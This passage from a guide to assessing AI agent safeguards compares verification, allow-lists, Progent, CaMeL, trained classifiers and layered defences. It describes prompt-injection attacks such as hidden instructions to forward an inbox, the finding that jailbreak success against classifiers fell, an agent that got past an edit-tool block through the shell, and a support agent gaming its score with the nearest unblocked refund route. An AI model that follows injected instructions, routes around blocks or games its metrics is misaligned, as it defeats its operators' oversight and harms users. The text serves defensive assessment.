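Nine of the 11 bugs in the first row could make servers crash or hang. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols themselves, but found none.

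To demonstrate a gap in IronFleet's specification, researchers changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer discarded repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour had never required the program to discard repeated requests. In a payment system, the same gap could let a repeated request trigger a second refund.

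Such protocols are hard to get right. In a one-year sample of bug reports from four unverified systems, Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing bug totals, because the unverified systems do far more and have many more users. But they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems after a long search, which is good evidence that the proofs had removed a whole class of fault.

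A sceptic can answer that the verified systems still crashed and lost data because assumptions behind the proofs didn't hold. One crash occurred when code that a tool had generated from verified source ran out of memory, a case the proof didn't cover.

These readings are compatible, and together they help a tester decide where to look. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools were typically only a few hundred lines, and the researchers' tests for them detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The study covered only three prototypes, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

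### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2, long the standard protection for Wi-Fi, begins with a handshake in which a device and a network confirm each other's identity and agree on a new key for encrypting their traffic. In 2005, Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford University published a proof that the handshake authenticates both sides and keeps the key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker within radio range could still decrypt some of the traffic.

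Their attack makes a device reinstall a key it is already using. This resets a counter, and the encryption is safe only if no counter value occurs twice with the same key. The attacker never learns the key, and both sides have still confirmed each other's identity, so both properties proved in 2005 still hold. The proof didn't cover when a device should install the key, or how many times, because its model didn't include installation.

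The encryption method also had a security proof, which assumed that counter values would never repeat. Neither proof showed that the handshake guaranteed this. Vendors fixed WPA2 with updates that stop devices from reinstalling a key already in use. An assessor who receives proofs for two parts of a system should check that each assumption in one proof is a conclusion of the other or has been tested.

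### Assumptions to request with a proof

An assessor should ask for a proof's assumptions in writing. For a proof about an agent's policy, the assumptions usually include the following, and she can test each one.

- The property describes the harm. Someone who didn't write the property lists requests that the system should refuse and checks that the property forbids them all. The assessor then weakens the policy on purpose, for example by deleting a deny rule. If the proof still succeeds, either the rule was redundant or the property is too weak.
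- The model can express the harm. She takes known routes to the harm, such as two simultaneous refunds or a private note copied into a post, and tries to write each one in the model's terms.
- The facts that the policy uses are true. She compares a sample of roles, group memberships and running totals with the original records, and finds out whether the agent can change them.
- The engine gives the same answers as the model. She runs a large number of generated requests through both, and asks which inputs the generator can't produce. Cedar's generators didn't systematically produce malformed policies, and the tests missed bugs there.
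- Every action passes through the engine, and the harness obeys a refusal. The agent attempts a harmless version of the forbidden action by each route, as in the tests for the content folder.
- The network, disk and memory behave as the proof supposes. On a copy of the system, she sends requests twice, simultaneously and out of order, and interrupts the system halfway through a payment. The payment records should still show no more than $100 for each customer.
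- The proving tool reports its own failures. She gives it a claim that she knows to be false, then stops it in the middle of a run. Neither should produce a pass.
- The proof applies to the installed version. She compares the policy in use with the one in the proof, and has the proof rerun whenever the policy, the engine or the list of tools changes.

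## Choosing a repair when a readable rule fails

When an assessor shows that two simultaneous refunds can get past the $100 limit, or that an agent can write to a protected folder through the shell, the quickest repair is to add the missing case to the rule. This takes minutes, and anyone can still read the result. Other repairs take longer, block legitimate work or cost more to run, but some leave an attacker with far fewer things to try.

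### Adding the missing case

Suppose a company rates its support agent by the share of complaints that customers withdraw, and the agent chooses whatever scores best. With invented figures, its options might look like this:

| What the agent can do | Complaints withdrawn | Cost per complaint | Rule that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay one refund of $150 | 95% | $150 | No refund above $100 |
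| Pay two refunds of $75 | 94% | $150 | No more than $100 in refunds per customer each month |
| Send a $150 voucher | 90% | $150 | No voucher above $100 |
| Cancel a $150 invoice | 89% | $150 | No cancelled invoices |
| Pass the complaint to a colleague | 60% | Staff time | |

The agent starts in the first row, and each new rule moves it down one row. After three rules its score has fallen by only six points, and the company still loses $150 on each complaint. The fourth rule makes the agent ask a colleague, but only if the table lists everything the agent can do.

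Eliezer Yudkowsky described this pattern in the Arbital entry *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring option available. A patch removes some options, and the system then picks the best one left. People usually design the patch around the option they have just seen, so similar options remain just outside it and score nearly as well for the same reason. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy and find it planning to give them heroin. When they forbid heroin, it turns to cocaine, and when they forbid every listed drug, it starts to research a new one. More options also become available as the system becomes more capable, so a patched system can behave well for months and then fail even though nobody has changed the rule.

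The argument against patching applies only when a system searches for ways to reach a goal, its options are too complicated to list, and people can't state exactly which results they want. Patching can succeed when one of these conditions is missing. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a rule against playing in the centre leaves no close substitute. Chess has too many positions to list, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning and doesn't need a patch for each bad move. The company could use either exception. If only four tools can give a customer anything of value, four rules cover them all until someone adds a fifth tool. Or the company could replace the four rules with a single limit on the total value each customer receives across all tools.

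An assessor can often tell from test records whether successive patches are making a safeguard harder to bypass. If testers need 5, 20 and 80 hours to get past three successive versions, the remaining holes are becoming harder to find. If they need 5, 6 and 5 hours, the next patch will probably add about as little protection as the last. Closing findings doesn't necessarily mean progress. In Meged's three rounds against Claude Code, each fix led him to the next hole.

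A critic replied below Yudkowsky's article that reasonable people wouldn't build a system that maximises a written goal minus a list of exceptions, so the argument counts against that design but has little bearing on better ones. Today's agents are language models, and their developers don't give them a formula like U(x). But Arbital includes any search in which a blocked option leads to a similar one. People trying to get past a filter search this way, and so did Bell Main's agent when the edit tool blocked it and it went through the shell.

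*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* contrasts adding patches to an AI with having it learn from them. Developers can learn from patches too. For example, a developer who notices that three rules about refunds, vouchers and invoices all concern value leaving the company can write a single limit on that value before the agent finds a fourth way to extract it.

### Turning a deny-list into an allow-list

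Replacing a deny-list with an allow-list means that anything the author forgot is blocked instead of permitted. Yudkowsky recommends allow-lists for advanced AI, which he thinks should work within approved strategies. Mistakes also become easier to notice, because an employee blocked by a missing entry will usually say so the same day, whereas nobody complains when a deny-list lets through something it should have blocked.

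The drawback is the time that employee loses. Suppose a team's coding agents run 2,000 commands a day, and a list of 40 commands covers 97% of them. The other 60 wait for a person, who needs a minute for each, or an hour a day. If she begins to approve them without reading, the approvals still cause delays but no longer protect the team. Adding commands to the list reduces the interruptions but gives an attacker more commands that run without approval. Entries also have to be narrow, as the web's lists of trusted hosts showed.

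*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how much narrow allow-list entries matter for agents. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, which asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. An allow-list of tools must include reading email and posting to Slack for the agent to do the task. Progent's rules also restrict the arguments, so the agent may read the 20 latest messages and post only to the user's own account. The injected instruction fails because the agent has no permission to send email.

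No one could write such a list in advance for every request. In Progent, a language model therefore drafts the rules from the user's request, before it has seen any untrusted text, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, the kind of program that checks access policies, then compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

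A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any change that would permit a new call needs approval. Even if an attacker's text fools the model that drafts the rules, the agent's permissions can't grow without that approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work and hides instructions in the material they read. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. In that test, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the policies, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policies and the expansions, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, few enough that a reviewer might read them. The researchers also tested a filter that selects whole tools and ignores their arguments. With this filter, more attacks succeeded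 and the agents completed fewer tasks, because it either removed a tool the task needed or left it fully available to the attacker.

On a second benchmark, attacks still succeeded in 3.9% of cases, mostly because a malicious tool had a name and description similar to a legitimate tool's. Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as a seller's text that persuades a shopping agent to favour one product, or attacks that change only what the agent tells its user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on policies being correct and complete. The policies are also harder to audit than their readability suggests, because a model writes a new one for every task and a reviewer can't read them all before approving the system.

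### Changing the design so that nobody has to judge content

Some repairs remove the question that the failed rule was trying to answer. The parameterised database query is the best known.

A shop's website might look up orders by surname. A carelessly written program builds the database command by joining pieces of text, with the visitor's input in the middle. The database receives one string, with nothing to mark which part came from the visitor. If the input contains a quotation mark, the database may treat it as the end of the surname and read the rest as part of the command. Blocking quotation marks would reject surnames such as O'Brien and still miss attacks that don't need one.

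With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a marked gap where the surname belongs. The database works out the command's structure before it fills the gap. It treats the surname as a separate value and only compares it with the surnames on file. Mrs O'Brien's orders are found correctly, and an attacker's text matches no surname. The command has the same structure for every input, including inputs that no tester has thought of.

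A reviewer can check this rule by reading the program and confirming that every query has a placeholder for the user's text. This is a property of the source code, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply and software can do much of the checking. But the problem returns if even one query in the program breaks the rule.

The refund limit has a similar repair, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a customer's story sounds honest. The payment system gives each customer an allowance of $100 a month, and every tool that pays money or issues a voucher must draw on it. The system handles requests one at a time and subtracts each amount before releasing anything, so two simultaneous requests can't spend the same $100.

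### Why language models lack this separation

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that developers can't repair prompt injection the way they repair SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database handles instructions differently from data, but a language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next one. Developers can mark part of the sequence as data or train a model to give some parts less weight, but the model itself enforces no boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

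David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, the program that overwrote the billing file. A programmer could repair that program, but David C argues that an operator can only reduce the risk from a language model and limit the damage. An operator should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can reach, and limit those tools with ordinary software. He advises against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

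His argument is about what happens inside a model. A developer can still separate instructions from data in the software around the model. He cites the paper on a system called CaMeL as one of the first major publications on doing so.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years and that this paper was an exception. CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads.

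*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks, "Find our new supplier's address in my inbox and send her the order form."

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a plan as a short program. The plan is to read the inbox, extract the supplier's address and send the form there. This model never sees the inbox.
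2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the messages and returns the address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in a message can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

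A message that tells the agent to forward the inbox has no effect, because the plan contains no such step. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes but can't add a new one. Similarly, with the parameterised query, the database fixes the command before it receives the surname.

A false address can send the form to the wrong person, whereas a false surname only brings up the wrong orders. An attacker who writes "my new address is ..." in a message gets the document without changing the plan. Only the policy in step 5 can stop this, perhaps by requiring the user's approval before a document goes to an address that came from an email. Someone has to write that policy. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which studies groups of CaMeL agents, used no policies in its experiments because choosing among the many possible ones would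 have been arbitrary.

### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

Two groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, adapted CaMeL's released code to run on the full benchmark. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, used the banking tasks to compare CaMeL with their own agent, Randori. Their figures below combine results from two models for CaMeL and three for Randori, with every task repeated three times. Some attacked CaMeL runs didn't finish, so its banking rows count only the attacked runs that did.

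| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, full benchmark | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL, banking, policies on | 36 of 96 (38%) | 0 of 588 |
| CaMeL, banking, policies off | 66 of 96 (69%) | 5 of 622 |
| Randori, banking | 103 of 144 (72%) | 2 of 1,296 |

In the *SecureClaw* comparison, Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but let some attacks through. Both groups have an interest in showing CaMeL's weaknesses, but both found that it stops attacks and leaves many tasks unfinished.

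In the banking rows, the policies seem to have halved the work done while stopping a handful of attacks. This partly reflects the benchmark. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of its 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that the plan would never contain, so separating the models is usually enough. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the other 47. The argument about CaMeL's plan doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, so it is stronger evidence for CaMeL than a count of zero on a fixed list of attacks.

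Running two models and a generated program also costs money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this approach used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median AgentDojo task. And some jobs don't fit a plan written in advance. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, cite a benchmark of open-ended tasks, where the agent must decide what to do from what it finds. CaMeL completed none of them. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes other researchers who openly accept this kind of loss, because their designs protect agents by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks.

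CaMeL can't help when the user asks the agent to obey a document. If the request is "pay the bill as this file says" and an attacker has changed the file, the user has authorised the attacker's payment. Both successful attacks on Randori worked this way, and Garby and colleagues report that several independent systems fail on similar cases. In another task, the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and CaMeL's planner wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file listed. With policies off, this gave the file's author the control that CaMeL was designed to withhold.

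The labels also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose track of information revealed when the program skips a step, and that its retry loop runs outside the part that tracks data. They built Randori in a language with a machine-checked proof that labels follow the data everywhere. Randori's planner may declare in advance that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data, which recovers some of the lost tasks. A reviewer can see each declaration in the plan, but too many declarations weaken the protection.

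Other work in 2026 has extended CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before any tool runs. Their system turns the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If it finds one, the planner tries again with that path as a counterexample. This catches violations that span several steps, which CaMeL's own policies can't naturally express because they examine one call at a time. The diagram also includes some paths that can't occur, so the check may reject a safe plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. An attacker can alter what the model sees, and one manipulated image got past even the strictest checks, although those checks raised token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

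The choice of policy can matter as much as the system that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced two policies with the same system on the AgentDojo benchmark. Both kept the attack success rate below 1%, but agents completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under one and 33.2% under the other. A team that finds such a system too restrictive should try another policy before abandoning the system.

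### Using a trained filter

None of this helps when the harm lies in the text itself, as with instructions for making a chemical weapon. Something has to judge the content, and a word list does that badly. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced trained filters of the same name as an alternative. Developers write rules in ordinary language for what is allowed, use a model to generate examples from them, and train the filters on those examples. Even someone who has read the rules can't work out from them what the filters will do with a given message.

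Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives results for the first version and its successor of January 2026:

| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% | 0.05% (total refusal rate) |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Main test result | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |

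The first version refuses about 3,800 of every million harmless requests, and the second refuses about 500. People who ask about chemistry for their work probably get more than their share of these refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a high-risk vulnerability as a single method that gets usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The paper's version of the older system had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The count alone is therefore only modest evidence that the successor is stronger, though the fall in refusals and cost is clear.

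In more than 1,700 hours of testing the successor, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions in nearly full detail. Nobody found one for an intermediate version in the company's reward programme for testers either, but experts outside the programme then broke that version with automated tools and a great deal of effort. Attackers who do get through may also receive worse answers. One method of disguising a request cut a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

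The string-match rule and the classifiers faced different attackers, so they can be compared only indirectly, but the difference is large. The agents in Irregular's tests got past a string-match rule in most of their runs, whereas paid testers needed tens of thousands of attempts for each serious vulnerability they found in the classifiers. An operator who chooses the classifier can no longer explain a verdict by pointing to a clause or correct a mistake by editing one line. The operator has to rely on measurements instead. Anthropic made these on its own product, and the operator must repeat them when the filter or the attackers change.

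### Putting safeguards in series

An operator who can't find one good safeguard may use several, each able to block a request. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of attempts exploit a blind spot that all three layers share, such as a language that none of them handles well. Of 1,000 attempts, those 50 pass every layer. Each layer also lets through 50 of the other 950, so it still stops 90% overall, but almost none of those 950 get past all three. About 50 attempts therefore succeed, instead of the one expected from the simple calculation.

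A fourth layer with the same blind spot would stop none of the 50 attempts that fall there, even if it stopped 90% of attempts overall like the others. A layer that stops only half of all attempts, including half of those in the blind spot, would cut the 50 to 25. When choosing another layer, an operator should therefore give more weight to how it differs from the existing ones than to its average score. This matters even more when attackers adapt, because once they find the blind spot they will use it every time, and the share of attempts that fall there will rise from 5% to 100%.

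An assessor can look for shared blind spots by collecting attacks that get past one layer and running them against another on its own. If the layers fail independently, the second should stop these attacks as often as it stops any others. Published results allow a rough version of this check. Progent let through about one in 40 of the attacks that succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, so the same proportion would leave 0.17%. Shi and colleagues measured 0.5% with Progent added. The difference is only a few attacks and could be chance, but it is what one would expect if attacks that succeed against a more resistant model are also harder for Progent to stop. The combination still stopped far more attacks than the model alone.

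Anthropic's successor system arranges its stages differently. A first stage that uses little computing examines every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger second stage, which decides whether to refuse. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first flags 99% of attacks and the second stops 95% of those, together they stop about 94%, less than either rate alone. This arrangement saves computing and avoids refusals, but it doesn't itself make the system more robust. Anthropic gained some robustness by combining two detectors in the second stage that tend to catch different things.

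Sequeira and colleagues use a similar arrangement for agents. A classifier allows or blocks the clear cases, an allow-list checks sensitive values in the doubtful ones, and a language model judges the rest. The system blocked 94.3% of otherwise successful injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. An assessor who is told that a system has three layers should ask whether every request passes through all of them.

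False alarms accumulate when each layer can block a request on its own. Three layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests can together block up to 3% of them. Each layer also needs its own owner and tests, or a team may leave the first layer broken because the others seem to be working.

### The five repairs compared

The examples call for different repairs. The refund limit can be built into the payment system, which can count money without interpreting anyone's words. Bell Main's folder needs a sandbox as well as a deny rule. The shop's ban on promising refunds is harder to fix, because detecting a promise requires interpreting what the words mean. A trained filter could catch most promises, and staff could answer questions about money where a mistake would be expensive.

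| Repair | Auditability | Robustness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the missing case | High at first, lower as exceptions accumulate | Closes the known route and holds only if the others can be listed | Little lost per patch, unless the new entry is broad |
| Replace a deny-list with an allow-list | High for a fixed list, lower if a model writes one for each task | Blocks unforeseen actions, but attackers can misuse permitted ones | Unlisted work waits for approval or stops |
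| Change the design | High for parameterised queries, moderate for CaMeL, whose plan changes with each request | Strong against data that tries to act as a command, weak against false data | Almost nothing lost for queries, about half the banking tasks for CaMeL with its policies on |
| Use a trained filter | Low, because nobody can derive a verdict from the written rules | Known only from testing, but good in Anthropic's tests | 0.05% of harmless requests refused, about 1% more computing |
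| Put safeguards in series | Only as high as that of the least readable layer | Better to the extent that the layers fail on different attacks | False alarms, delays and upkeep add up |
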